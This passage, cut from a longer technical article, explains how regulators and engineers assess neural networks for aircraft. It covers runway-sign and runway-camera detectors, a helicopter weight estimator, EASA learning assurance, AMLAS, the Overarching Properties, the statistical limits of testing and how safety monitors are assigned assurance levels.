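The evidence that the network works is much weaker. The 95 per cent "precision" target for normal pictures measures the share of real signs that the network finds, which most engineers call recall, so it does not limit false detections. Fifty real pictures are also too few. Even if the network had found the sign in every one, its true miss rate could be almost 6 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, just outside the requirement. Because the team split the simulator pictures at random, views of the same sign from slightly different positions could be in both the training and test sets. An inspector could find every level D objective met and still know rather little about how well the network would work at an unfamiliar airport. That may be tolerable at level D, since a wrong reading does little harm while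 the pilot is looking out of the window.

### A second network for level C

The safety monitor variant needs level C, which again raises the questions about low-level requirements and coverage. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues address them by adding a second network of a different design, Faster R-CNN, and making the two as unlike each other as they can. The second network has a 50-layer core, while the first has 19 layers. Different people built the two networks in different programming languages and trained them on pictures from different flight simulators. The requirements also call for different hardware. They argue that two such networks are unlikely to be making the same mistake if they agree, so each can stay at level D while the pair counts as level C.

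A simple conventional component compares their outputs. It passes on a detection only if both networks give the same type of sign and their boxes around it overlap enough. The measure of overlap is the area that the boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and the threshold is 0.32. This is lenient. Two equal boxes that are half a sign's width apart share a third of their total area, or 0.33, and pass. The team chose the value to keep the system available more than 95 per cent of the time, and derived it from a curve fitted to the overlaps in the simulator tests. (They report that the overlaps have a mean of 0.66 and a standard deviation of 0.54, but a quantity between 0 and 1 with that mean cannot have a standard deviation above 0.47.)

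The comparison detects an error only when the two networks' outputs differ. If both networks miss a "do not enter" sign, their outputs match and the error goes undetected. If only one misses it, the component blocks the output and marks it invalid. If each network finds 95 per cent of signs and they err independently, both find the same sign only about 90 per cent of the time. The pair therefore gives fewer wrong readings but more often gives no valid output. This can be worthwhile because a failure the crew knows about is usually less severe than a hidden one.

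The level C version adds checks on the data. Written requirements list the airports, weather, times of day, distances, camera heights and sideways offsets that the pictures must include, and a tool links each picture to the requirements it helps meet, which makes gaps visible. For instance, the listed distances run from 10 to 16 metres, although the system is supposed to recognise signs up to 75 metres away. The categories allow 1,296 combinations, and the first network's 500 pictures can cover fewer than half of them.

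Dmitriev and colleagues assess 23 of the objectives that level C adds. They report that they met 14 directly and covered another four, which concern testing the executable code, by testing the network model instead. They justify the remaining five by the two-network architecture. Four of these are the traceability and coverage objectives that the toy network could not meet. For the fifth, on how parts of the code interact, their table refers to conventional analysis, which they did not carry out. The second network gives a different reason for confidence without making the first network traceable. That reason depends on how independent the two networks' errors are. The study measured how often the networks disagreed in simulation, but not how often they were both wrong at once on real runways.

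Regulators may not accept the step from D to C. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, report that EASA allows no reduction in level simply because a machine-learning component is part of a larger system. Read strictly, this rules out the level C design, but it could also mean only that developers can't claim a reduction without a specific argument, which using two dissimilar networks might provide.

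Levels B and A are harder still. If the same one-level reduction applied, each network in a level B pair would have to meet level C alone, a requirement the classifier avoids. The stricter coverage rules at these levels add little, since two pictures satisfied them for the toy network. The extra independent checking doesn't help much either, because an independent reviewer cannot interpret the weights any better than the author can. The team has left the autonomous variant for future work. EASA said it would at first accept only applications whose machine-learning parts contain no level A or B items.

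### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

Even if nobody can explain a network's weights, engineers can examine how the weights were produced and what the finished network does. Learning assurance is based on this idea. EASA developed it with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds neural-network flight software, and called their first joint report, published in 2020, a major step towards defining it. EASA defines learning assurance as the planned actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, generalise well enough and be robust.

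Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down the left side and testing coming up the right. The EASA and Daedalean process puts a V for learning before the V for implementation, which makes a W. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe the steps, which for the runway camera would run as follows:

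1. **Requirements.** The team decides what the camera must detect and under what conditions.
2. **Data management.** It collects and labels pictures that match those conditions, and divides them into training, validation and test sets.
3. **Planning the learning.** Before training, it chooses the measures of success, the candidate designs, and the software and hardware to train them on.
4. **Training.** It trains the candidates, compares them on the validation set and keeps the best.
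5. **Verifying the trained network.** It runs the chosen network on the test set, works out how far the result should carry over to new pictures, and passes the failures to the safety assessment.
6. **Implementation.** It converts the network to run on the aircraft's computer.
7. **Verifying the implementation.** It checks speed and memory use, and whether the network is still as accurate as it was on the workstation.
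8. **Independent verification of data and learning.** Somebody confirms that the team used the data correctly throughout and that the data fit the requirements.

Tests of the whole system against its requirements follow, as for any other equipment.

The fifth step works only if the test set was not used in the earlier ones. Cima and colleagues correct a misleading phrase about this in the first report, and warn that testing several models on the same test set can invalidate the guarantees unless the team controls it carefully. When the sign classifier's first test results fell short, its developers studied the failures, added training pictures, corrected faulty labels and tested again until it passed. This is a natural way to improve a network, but the resulting score will tend to overstate how well it performs.

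Learning assurance does not solve the traceability problem. Dmitriev and colleagues compared the level C objectives with EASA's 2023 guidance and found no counterpart for the four traceability and coverage objectives that they had to justify by architecture. EASA instead asks for evidence about data, performance, robustness and generalisation, including a numerical bound on how much worse the network may perform on new inputs. It also asks for "explainability", meaning understandable information for engineers and users about how the system reaches its results. These requirements probably suit a neural network better, but they replace knowledge of why the software behaves as it does with statistics about how it has behaved so far.

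### A helicopter that estimates its own weight

Helicopters have no sensor for their total weight, so crews add up the weights of the empty helicopter, people, fuel and cargo, using pessimistic figures. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that estimates the weight at take-off from 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power, sampled twice a second for 25 time steps. A better estimate could improve terrain warnings and show more accurately when parts need replacing. The team, from Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA, assumes level C and concentrates on the second half of the W.

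No known formula gives the right weight for a set of readings, so the requirements are statistical:

| Measure | Required on test data | Result | Required with 99% confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error, as a share of maximum take-off weight | Below 3% | 1.9% | Below 3.15% | Below 2% |
| Share of the variation in weight that the network explains | Above 80% | 84.9% | Above 76% | Above 82.8% |

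To calculate the confidence figures, a program drew 10,000 random samples, with repeats allowed, from the errors on 2,110 test cases and recalculated the result for each sample to see how much it varied. This accounts for chance in the choice of test cases, but only if they come from the same kind of flying the helicopter will do in future. A separate function marks the estimate invalid when a reading falls outside the range the developers allowed for.

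A network with a low average error can also make a few bad estimates. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of an earlier version in which the mean error was 0.053 on the network's internal scale and the largest was 0.55, about ten times as much. The designers' limit for the largest error was 1.0. The average may be what matters for maintenance planning, but a single gross underestimate could matter much more for a warning that depends on one take-off.

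The 2025 paper is mainly about whether the aircraft's computer still computes the function that the developers tested. It calls this semantics preservation, meaning that if the trained network meets its accuracy limits, the version on board must meet them too. The paper calculates how much the two versions can differ from the margin between the trained network's error and the limit. For example, the network's mean error was 0.053 and the limit was 0.07, so the on-board version stays within the limit if it never differs from the trained one by more than 0.017. The paper repeats this calculation for eight measures and uses the smallest tolerance, 0.008. With ordinary 32-bit numbers on an avionics processor, the largest difference was 0.0000007. Versions with much coarser numbers, such as 12-bit integers, differed by 0.02 or more and failed.

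However, the tolerance of 0.008 looks too generous. The formula behind it uses the network's average signed error, in which overestimates and underestimates cancel, but rounding could make the overestimates higher and the underestimates lower. Suppose two estimates are wrong by +1 and −1, and the on-board version moves each 0.1 further from the true value. The mean squared error rises from 1 to 1.21, but the formula allows for a rise to only 1.01. Using the average size of the errors instead lowers the tolerance to about 0.003. The 32-bit version still passes easily, but a 16-bit floating-point version that the authors accepted becomes borderline.

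The 2026 study avoids the issue by requiring bit-identical output. Eight of nine combinations of processor, compiler and number format achieved this on the test set. In the ninth, the compiler had merged multiplication and addition into one instruction, which rounds once instead of twice. For example, in three-digit arithmetic, 1.23 × 4.56 rounds to 5.61, and subtracting 5.60 leaves 0.01. Without the intermediate rounding, the answer is 0.0088. The ninth combination also matched once a compiler option was set to forbid the merged instruction.

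Valot and colleagues also changed the network to make it easier to verify. They limited certain internal values to between 0 and 1, then proved mathematically that no intermediate result can overflow. Their method follows ranges of values through the network instead of individual inputs. In the toy network, where both inputs lie between 0 and 1, h₁ must lie between 0 and 1.5 and h₂ between 0 and 2, so z must lie between −3 and 2. This range is wider than the true one, −2 to 1, because h₁ and h₂ can't reach their extremes independently, but it is safe to use because it contains every value z can take. The proof covers every permitted input, which testing cannot do, but it only limits the size of the numbers and doesn't show that the estimated weight is right.

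Valot and colleagues keep the weights in a data file, separate from the code, so that they can retrain the network without changing the software. This choice may prove contentious. DO-178C permits such files but requires verification of all behaviour that results from their contents. Dmitriev and colleagues had rejected the idea because they considered this impossible for a large network. Valot and colleagues verify that the file is intact, that the weights stay within set limits and that the network meets its statistical requirements. These checks do not cover all behaviour, and a regulator would have to decide whether they are enough.

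Careful implementation work of this kind makes the network behave on the aircraft as it did on the workstation. It cannot correct errors in the function the network computes, so a bit-perfect copy of the toy network would still miss the grey truck.

### Where the rules stand

In early December 2026, most of the texts that would make learning assurance an accepted means of compliance were still drafts. Several of these texts refer to EASA's "AI levels", which describe how people and machines share the work and are unrelated to design assurance levels. Level 1 AI assists a person, level 2 cooperates with one, and level 3 can operate with little or no human intervention.

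| Text | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 (March 2024) | Published guidance, not a rule | AI levels 1 and 2; mainly supervised learning before use |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 (June 2026) | Draft | Adds AI level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 (November 2025) | Proposed rule material | General specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU AI Act |
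| ED-324/ARP6983, from EUROCAE and SAE | Draft | Frozen networks from supervised learning, up to level C |

EASA (2026) asked for comments on Proposed Issue 03 by 12 August. It consulted on Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 for three months from November 2025 and does not appear to have published its response to the comments. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the agency planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA was moving towards such domain-specific requirements.

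ED-324, which SAE will publish as ARP6983, matters most to developers because it would connect the learning steps to DO-178C and DO-254. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reports about 1,800 comments from a first ballot that closed in April 2025 and gives a publication target of June 2026. *WG-114*, the web page of the EUROCAE committee responsible, still lists the document as a draft and gives a new target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases should follow in mid-2027.

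The first edition will leave out information security, human factors and networks that keep learning in service. It also offers no route to levels A and B, on which the committee could not agree. The draft excludes unsupervised learning, which the weight estimator's designers want to use for a second model that recognises unfamiliar inputs.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA also has a more basic concern, that the draft emphasizes the development process over evaluation of the finished network. The agency wants applicants to set requirements for properties of the network itself, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and how completely the data cover the valid inputs, and then to show that the deployed system meets them. This departs from DO-178C, which relies on disciplined development. The FAA's approach suits a level D adviser, because testing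 can reasonably establish its performance. It would be much harder to use at level A, where testing would take billions of hours.

### Has anyone certified an airborne network?

It is unclear whether a regulator has certified a deep neural network for use aboard a civil aircraft. The best-known candidate is PilotEye, a camera system from Daedalean and the avionics maker Avidyne designed to detect other aircraft, drones and birds. Future Transport News' *Behind the Scenes*, an article written from the company's perspective, says that Avidyne applied for FAA approval in December 2021, with EASA reviewing the system in parallel. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* reported that the developers expected a certificate by early 2025. In mid-2025, Daedalean's Bas Gouverneur told Scerri that the company had developed a certification method with both agencies,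 but this does not establish that PilotEye had been certified. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals of machine-learning systems by the end of 2025, but there appears to be no public announcement confirming them.

The clearest regulatory success is a more modest project at Collins Aerospace, where a compact neural network replaced a computationally heavy algorithm in a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The company deliberately chose a level D function for the trial. It gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, the training data and process, and test results. The two agreed on a method of compliance in an approved "issue paper", which the FAA uses to settle novel questions case by case. Being only one part of a larger system did not reduce the assurance required of the network.

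That agreement settles how Collins may show compliance, but does not by itself approve any equipment. The case was also unusually favourable because the older algorithm can supply a reference answer for any flight, so testers can compare the network with it as often as they like. A camera system that detects trucks has no such algorithm to check against. Pilots can also ignore a poor recommendation from the Collins network.

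## What can support confidence when no standard covers the network

Collins Aerospace's agreement with the FAA shows that a developer can sometimes satisfy a regulator without a standard written for the technology. Many engineers would still, with good reason, be uneasy about calling a safety function assured when nobody has checked it against a standard.

### What a standard adds

Without a standard, developers choose their own pass marks. Dmitriev and colleagues chose theirs arbitrarily for a runway sign reader, which is harmless in research but would be worrying in a company with a delivery deadline. A standard gives every developer of a runway alert the same objectives, and a regulator who has read many compliance files can more easily spot a weak one.

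A standard also gives an outside assessor criteria to check against. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) describes the European Union's rules for industrial machinery that apply from January 2027. Under these rules, authorities presume that a product meets the legal safety requirements if it conforms to certain officially listed standards. If a safety component uses machine learning, an independent "notified body" must also assess it. But Locherer and colleagues find that notified bodies have not yet accepted any systematic method for assessing AI.

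The strongest argument for the avionics standards is probably their good record over decades of airline service. However, nobody knows how much each objective contributed to that record, and a new standard for neural networks would start without one. Aviation standards also rest on expert consensus about best practice. *Arguing machine learning assurance for certification* (Varchev, Staudacher and colleagues, 2025) points out that best practice is hard to establish for machine learning, especially when developers can't test in flight before certification.

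One argument against requiring a standard is that a product can comply and still be unsafe. The toy network passed the coverage test for level A but missed a large grey truck. Another is that before a committee can write a good standard, somebody must have reasons to believe its methods work, and those reasons can't be that a product complies with the standard. Reasons good enough to persuade the committee should also count when a regulator examines a single product.

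*Understanding the Overarching Properties*, a NASA memorandum (Holloway, 2019), imagines an oracle who is never wrong. If a set of properties is sufficient for approval, and the oracle confirms that a product has all of them, a regulator can approve the product without knowing how it was built. Real regulators have no oracle, so they need evidence that the properties are sufficient and that the product has them. When there is a standard, a committee has already vouched for the criteria, and the developer can concentrate on the product. Without one, the developer has to defend the criteria too, which is possible but harder, and leaves more room for error.

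When no standard covers a neural network, engineers usually support confidence in it with a safety argument, a structured set of claims, reasons and evidence that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. According to Locherer and colleagues, the first standards on AI and safety, such as ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles, also require developers to write one, and just checking off a list of requirements is not enough for AI. Developers want their own argument to succeed, so someone else should look for flaws in it.

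### AMLAS: an argument from the hazard to the installed network

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building a safety argument about one trained component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains it with a hypothetical stop-sign detector for a self-driving car. Its six stages involve much the same work as EASA's learning assurance, but at each stage the developer also fills in a template of claims and evidence. Together, the completed templates form the safety argument. AMLAS starts from safety requirements that other engineers have already derived for the whole system, so *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) tells developers not to use it without other standards,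 such as ARP4754A.

Suppose the developer of the runway camera claims that it warns the flight crew about a vehicle on the runway early enough for them to abort the landing.

**Scope.** The developer starts with the hazard, an aircraft landing on an occupied runway, and works out what the network must do to help prevent it. If the crew needs the warning 15 seconds before touchdown and the aircraft is flying at 70 metres per second, it is still more than a kilometre from the touchdown point. At that distance, a truck 2.5 metres wide covers only about four pixels in an image 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view. A network that finds 99 per cent of trucks from 200 metres away may be useless for giving this warning.

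Paterson and colleagues derive the stop-sign requirements in the same way, from the acceptable number of missed signs, the car's speed and its braking distance. The detector must find the sign in 95 per cent of the video frames where one is within 80 metres on the car's path. False detections must occur in fewer than 1 per cent of frames, and the detector must place real signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

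**Requirements for the network.** Next, the developer turns these needs into requirements that can be measured on a trained network. Paterson and colleagues combine all three into a "mean average precision" of at least 0.90, a score that rises when the detector finds more signs, makes fewer false detections and draws more accurate boxes. They add that developers must show that a network meeting this threshold also meets the original requirements. It may not, because a detector that never gives a false detection but misses the sign in one frame in ten can score 0.90, although the original requirement allows it to miss only one in twenty. A single score is convenient for choosing between networks, but keeping the separate limits would be better for safety.

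The network must also stay above the threshold as conditions vary. The example lists levels of rain, fog, glare, daylight, obstruction and damage to the sign, giving 1,728 combinations.

**Data.** The developer has to show that the pictures are relevant to the real setting, are labelled accurately, include enough examples of each kind, and cover all the conditions. For the runway camera, this would mean pictures taken from the right height and distance, labels that include half-hidden trucks, and enough pictures of occupied runways, which are rare in ordinary flying. In the stop-sign example, the pictures come from Germany, so the team has to remove signs that British roads don't use. The team also adds synthetic pictures of heavy rain because it has too few real ones. This is reasonable, but someone then needs to show that the artificial rain affects the network as real rain does.

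**Training.** The team records why it chose the network's design and training method. If several networks pass, the team compares their missed and false detections and decides which balance of the two is safest for the vehicle.

**Verification.** People other than the developers then test the chosen network on pictures the developers have never seen, including difficult cases such as obscured signs in fog and poor light. The testers learn a lot about how the network handles difficult cases, but they can't calculate a failure rate in service, because they deliberately include more of these cases than the car will normally meet. A developer who wants a failure rate needs a separate, representative test. For some networks, the testers can also prove that small changes to a picture will not change the answer, although the methods do not yet work on many networks of industrial size.

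**Deployment.** Finally, engineers repeat the tests on the computer that will run the network and set up monitoring to detect when conditions no longer match their assumptions. They may have to return to identifying hazards and work through the process again. Paterson and colleagues cite a system for diagnosing prostate cancer whose use in clinics revealed hazards its designers had not identified.

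Teams have applied AMLAS to sepsis treatment, emergency braking for pedestrians and wildfire alerts. The wildfire team built a complete argument around two hazards, missing a real emergency and reporting a false one, which are also the main hazards of a runway alert. These projects show that the method is usable, but not yet that systems developed with it have fewer accidents. Paterson and colleagues still consider how to define precise safety metrics and how to justify the choice of data to be open questions.

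### The Overarching Properties

The FAA has supported a more general approach. In December 2015 it brought together experts from industry and government to look for a small set of properties that could justify approving any airborne system, whatever its technology. They settled on three, which Holloway defines roughly as follows:

- **Intent:** the developers' written description of what the product should do is a correct and complete record of what is needed, including what the safety assessment and the regulations demand.
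- **Correctness:** the product does what the description requires under foreseeable operating conditions, both normal and abnormal.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the description does not require has no unacceptable effect on safety.

A product needs all three properties. The group tried to write criteria for judging whether a product has them, but case studies in 2018 exposed deficiencies, so it turned to explicit arguments instead. The properties therefore define what a developer must show, but not how to show it. The hazard assessment and the design assurance level must exist first, and the properties do not replace them. Holloway acknowledges that the group assumes the three properties are sufficient and has not conclusively demonstrated it. The memorandum is not official guidance.

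For the runway camera, Intent fails if the developers ask for warnings about vehicles "more than a metre high" but the airport uses lower baggage trailers. Correctness fails if the description includes night landings but the camera overlooks trucks at night. Innocuity is hard to check, because the same weights that make the toy network sound the alert for a scrap of white paper also let it find trucks.

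Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, tried to solve this problem in a study that the FAA sponsored but does not treat as policy. Their hypothetical system steers an aircraft towards the runway centreline after touchdown. A small network takes a picture reduced to 128 grey values and estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it is pointing. Other researchers had trained several versions on simulator pictures of a single runway. The table gives the mean squared error on test pictures, with the errors of the two outputs added together:

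| Test pictures | Network trained on afternoon pictures | Network trained on all conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Afternoon | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Morning | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Overcast | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Night | 68.9 | 15.7 |

If tested only in daylight, the afternoon network would seem about as good as the other. Even the better network's error is four to six times as large at night as by day, which its average error of 6.4 over all 26,396 test pictures does not show. To show Correctness, the developer would have to address the night result, or exclude night landings from the description and defend that choice under Intent. All the pictures also come from a camera on the right wing, while the proposed system also has cameras on the nose and left wing.

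Paul and colleagues replace the usual Innocuity check with a list of failure conditions, because nobody can say which part of a network serves which requirement. Developers must identify every way in which the network could contribute to an unacceptable effect, then prevent or contain each one through requirements on the network or on the equipment that uses its output. They infer that no part of the network can then do unacceptable harm. This follows only if the list is complete, which they concede is hard to prove. In their example, the flight computer compares three networks and reports a failure if all three disagree for ten cycles in a row. It would not detect a failure if darkness caused all three to make the same error.

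A product can also have Innocuity without Intent or Correctness. Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, mention a network that monitors the health of a battery in an aircraft's power supply. Its assessors established Innocuity, but could not fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness because of doubts about whether the data were representative. Such a monitor may be safe to have on board, but nobody should rely on its output yet.

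AMLAS gives developers much more detailed instructions, while the Overarching Properties are better at exposing what an argument has left out. In either case, an accuracy score answers only a small part of what a regulator should ask about the runway camera:

| Question | AMLAS stage | Property | Does a test accuracy score answer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the alert do, how early, and what follows if it doesn't? | Scope | Intent | No |
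| Do the limits set for the network secure a timely warning? | Requirements | Intent | No |
| Do the pictures match the airports, weather and camera? | Data | Intent and Correctness | No; the score depends on it |
| Why this network rather than another? | Training | Correctness | Only if the others took the same test |
| Does it meet each limit on new pictures, in each condition? | Verification | Correctness | Partly; it gives the average |
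| Does it still work on the aircraft's computer? | Deployment | Correctness | No |
| What happens to the aircraft when it is wrong? | Scope and deployment | Innocuity | No |

### How much a clean test record proves

Testing can still provide some of the best evidence in either kind of argument, and simple mathematics shows how far it goes. Suppose a network has an unknown probability *p* of failing each test, and it passes *n* tests in a row. If the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence, set this chance to 5 per cent:

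(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p when p is small.

After *n* tests without a failure, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the network's failure probability is below about 3/*n*. A network with a higher failure probability would pass all *n* tests less than one time in twenty. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, 2.996, rounded up.

If each test is one hour of operation, the bound gives the test times reported earlier for conventional software. The last column assumes a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

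| Failure probability to rule out | Tests without failure | One system running continuously | Fleet of 1,000 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4 months | 9 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 34 years | 5 weeks |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | 340,000 years | 1,000 years |

A single failure raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. If the developers respond by retraining the network, the count starts again from zero because the retrained network is a different one.

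Two papers from 1993 are the classic statements of what this means for software. In one of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability such software needs, because doing so would take an impractical amount of testing. Running several separately written versions does not avoid the problem, because developers would have to show that the versions fail independently, and experiments can't show that at such low failure rates either.

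Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. In one argument, they considered an observer who initially treats all failure rates as equally likely. After a system runs for *T* hours without failing, this observer should put the chance of another *t* hours without failure at *T*/(*T* + *t*). So 1,000 failure-free hours justify only even odds of another 1,000. An observer with good reasons for optimism could expect more, but would have to justify those reasons. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that combining tests with other evidence, such as good engineering practice, would let developers demonstrate higher dependability, though not enough for the most extreme targets.

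Neither paper denies that a program might fail less than once in a billion hours, but it is hard to know that one does. Both papers concern conventional software, where a reviewer can at least read the code and follow its logic. Confidence in a neural network depends more on testing, so the limits of testing matter more.

The 3/*n* bound also depends on several assumptions, and tests of neural networks can easily violate them:

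- **The tests are independent.** A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 3,000 in five minutes. If they all show the same truck from nearly the same angle, they amount to something closer to one test than to 3,000.
- **The tests represent real use.** Suppose the network always fails on wet runways at night, which make up 1 per cent of landings, and the test set contains none. It can pass 3,000 tests and still fail once in every 100 landings.
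- **Somebody knows the right answers.** If the person labelling the pictures overlooks the same distant truck as the network, the tester records a success.
- **The developers did not select the network by its result on this test.** Imagine twenty candidates, each with a true failure probability of 1 in 1,000. Each has a 5 per cent chance of passing 2,995 tests, so if their errors are independent, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass. That one is no better than the rest. This is why AMLAS keeps the verification pictures away from the developers.

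### From errors per picture to failures in service

A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 36,000 an hour, so an error rate of 1 in 1,000 pictures gives 36 errors an hour. If every error counted as a failure of the alert, a target of 10⁻⁵ failures per flight hour would require an error rate below about 1 in 3.6 billion pictures.

An error on a single picture need not matter, but errors cluster, and the effect on safety depends on how they cluster. Those 36 errors might be isolated, so that a simple filter would remove them, or they might come in one unbroken run of 3.6 seconds while a truck is in the glare of the sun. Only the unbroken run threatens the aircraft, although the error rate is the same in both cases.

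Missed vehicles and false alarms also need different units. The network can miss a vehicle only when one is present, so the natural measure is misses per encounter, which engineers can multiply by the number of encounters per hour. A false alarm can happen whenever the system is on, so the natural measure is false alarms per hour. The AMLAS stop-sign detector is allowed to report a false sign in almost 1 per cent of frames, which is nearly 360 false detections an hour at ten frames a second. That rate is tolerable only if later components filter out nearly all of them.

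*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives a limit for each image from a safety target. Its example is a network that recognises "no entry" signs while an aircraft taxis, so that the system can warn the crew. A silent failure to warn is a minor failure condition, with a target of 10⁻³ per flight hour. Pai allocates part of this target to other possible causes and assumes two such signs per flight. The network may then fail to confirm a sign in at most 2 out of 10,000 taxi operations.

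It may seem odd to give a frozen network a failure probability at all, since the same picture always produces the same answer. The chance lies in which pictures the camera will take. Pai therefore defines the failure probability as the combined probability of all the inputs that the network gets wrong:

P(failure) = Σ P(x), summed over every input x to which the network gives a wrong answer.

The system looks at twelve pictures before it decides. At 30 knots, an aircraft needs about 66 metres to stop, including three seconds for the pilot to react. If the network has to start recognising the sign at 85 metres, it has about 1.2 seconds, which implies roughly ten pictures a second. The system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six of the twelve pictures, so it fails when the network misses seven or more. If misses are independent and each has probability *p*, the chance of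 failure is

P(7 or more misses) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ(1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i = 7 to 12,

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* pictures the network misses. The result equals the target of 2 in 10,000 when *p* is about 0.124. Pai sets the limit at 0.1, which gives about 1 in 20,000, a comfortable margin. A network that misses a tenth of the pictures could apparently be part of a system that misses almost no signs.

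This depends on the independence assumption, which Pai acknowledges is false, because consecutive pictures of the same sign are very similar. In the extreme case, a network that misses a sign once misses it in all twelve pictures, so the system fails for one sign in ten, 500 times the target. In a milder and more realistic case, low sun falls on one sign in 100, and the network misses 80 per cent of the pictures of those signs and about 9.3 per cent of the other pictures. Its average miss rate is still 0.1, as required, but the system confirms almost none of the sunlit signs. It therefore misses about one sign in 100 overall, roughly 49 times the target.

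Pai replies that the formula is only for setting requirements, and that testers must verify every requirement, including the one for whole taxi operations, using realistic, correlated sequences. With that condition, the method is useful for design because it tells developers roughly how good the network must be before they train it. However, Pai also describes the per-picture limit as part of a tolerable worst case. The low-sun example shows that this is too generous, because a network can meet the limit for single pictures and fail the one that matters for safety. The requirements also leave out false detections, which Pai admits makes them too optimistic.

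Measuring single pictures also doesn't save much testing. Pai calculates that developers need 26,393 independent pictures for the chance that the measured miss rate differs from the true one by more than 0.012 to be below 1 in 1,000. If the twelve pictures of one approach are nearly identical, developers need about 26,000 separate approaches rather than 2,200. Testing the target for whole signs directly would take about 15,000 approaches without a failure for 95 per cent confidence, by the 3/*n* rule, or 34,500 for 99.9 per cent.

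An airline with 50 aircraft, each making five flights a day and passing two signs per flight, could collect 15,000 approaches to signs in a month. The warnings would be switched off, and someone would check the recordings afterwards. But the aircraft would pass many of the same signs repeatedly, in the same season and similar light, so the number of independent tests would be much smaller.

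## When a network is the safeguard, and when safeguards surround it

In their work on runway signs, Dmitriev and colleagues use "safety monitor" for two different things. One is the neural network that reads the signs and can brake the aircraft. The other is a small conventional program that compares two networks' outputs. The designs look similar on a block diagram, but in the first the network is the safeguard, so the protection depends on how well it works. In the second the safeguard is a program that engineers can specify, read and test, and they hope it will reduce the evidence they need about the networks.

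### The level a safety monitor needs

Suppose a computer moves an airliner's elevator, the surface that pitches the nose up and down. A wrong movement could be catastrophic, so the computer's software needs level A. The manufacturer might find it cheaper to add a small monitor that detects wrong movements and disconnects the computer. As *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* points out, this turns a malfunction into a loss of function, which is often less serious.

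DO-178B, the 1992 edition of *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification* (since replaced by DO-178C), lets the manufacturer lower the computer's software to the level that matches the loss of its function. The monitor's software must then be "assigned the software level associated with the most severe failure condition category" of the function it watches, here level A. The monitor must also detect the faults it is meant to detect "under all necessary conditions", and the failure that causes the hazard must not also disable it.

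ARP4754, the SAE guidance for whole systems, follows the same logic. According to Littlewood and Rushby's *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2010), it suggested building a level A system from a level C operational channel and a level A monitor. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) describes this as a typical use of the 2010 edition of ARP4754, with simple, easily verified technology in the monitor.

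Now suppose the manufacturer uses a DNN as the monitor, trained to recognise elevator faults from speeds, loads and vibrations. The DNN would need level A, and no standard yet describes how a network can reach it. Without level A, the manufacturer cannot use the DNN to justify lowering the elevator computer's level. The airline could perhaps still carry the DNN as an extra, and it might catch real faults, but the elevator computer would need as much assurance as if the DNN were not there. The rule is less of an obstacle for milder hazards. If the worst malfunction is minor, the monitor needs only level D, which a network can probably reach.

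The coverage condition is also hard for a network to meet. Between 2022 and 2025, a group from the Brazilian, European, American and Canadian aviation authorities worked out a common approach to development errors that could defeat several parts of a critical system at once. In the resulting report, the Certification Management Team's *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft*, the group expects applicants to say whether a monitor covers a problem fully or partly, and to describe the cases it misses. Nobody can list those cases for a DNN, although an engineer can for some other monitors. For example, a monitor that disconnects the computer when the elevator is more than five degrees from the position the pilot commanded will miss any error below five degrees.

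The group also wants assurance that one development error cannot affect both the function and its monitor. If the elevator's designers and the other engineers who trained the DNN used the same simulator, and it modeled icing incorrectly, both the elevator and the DNN could respond incorrectly to ice.

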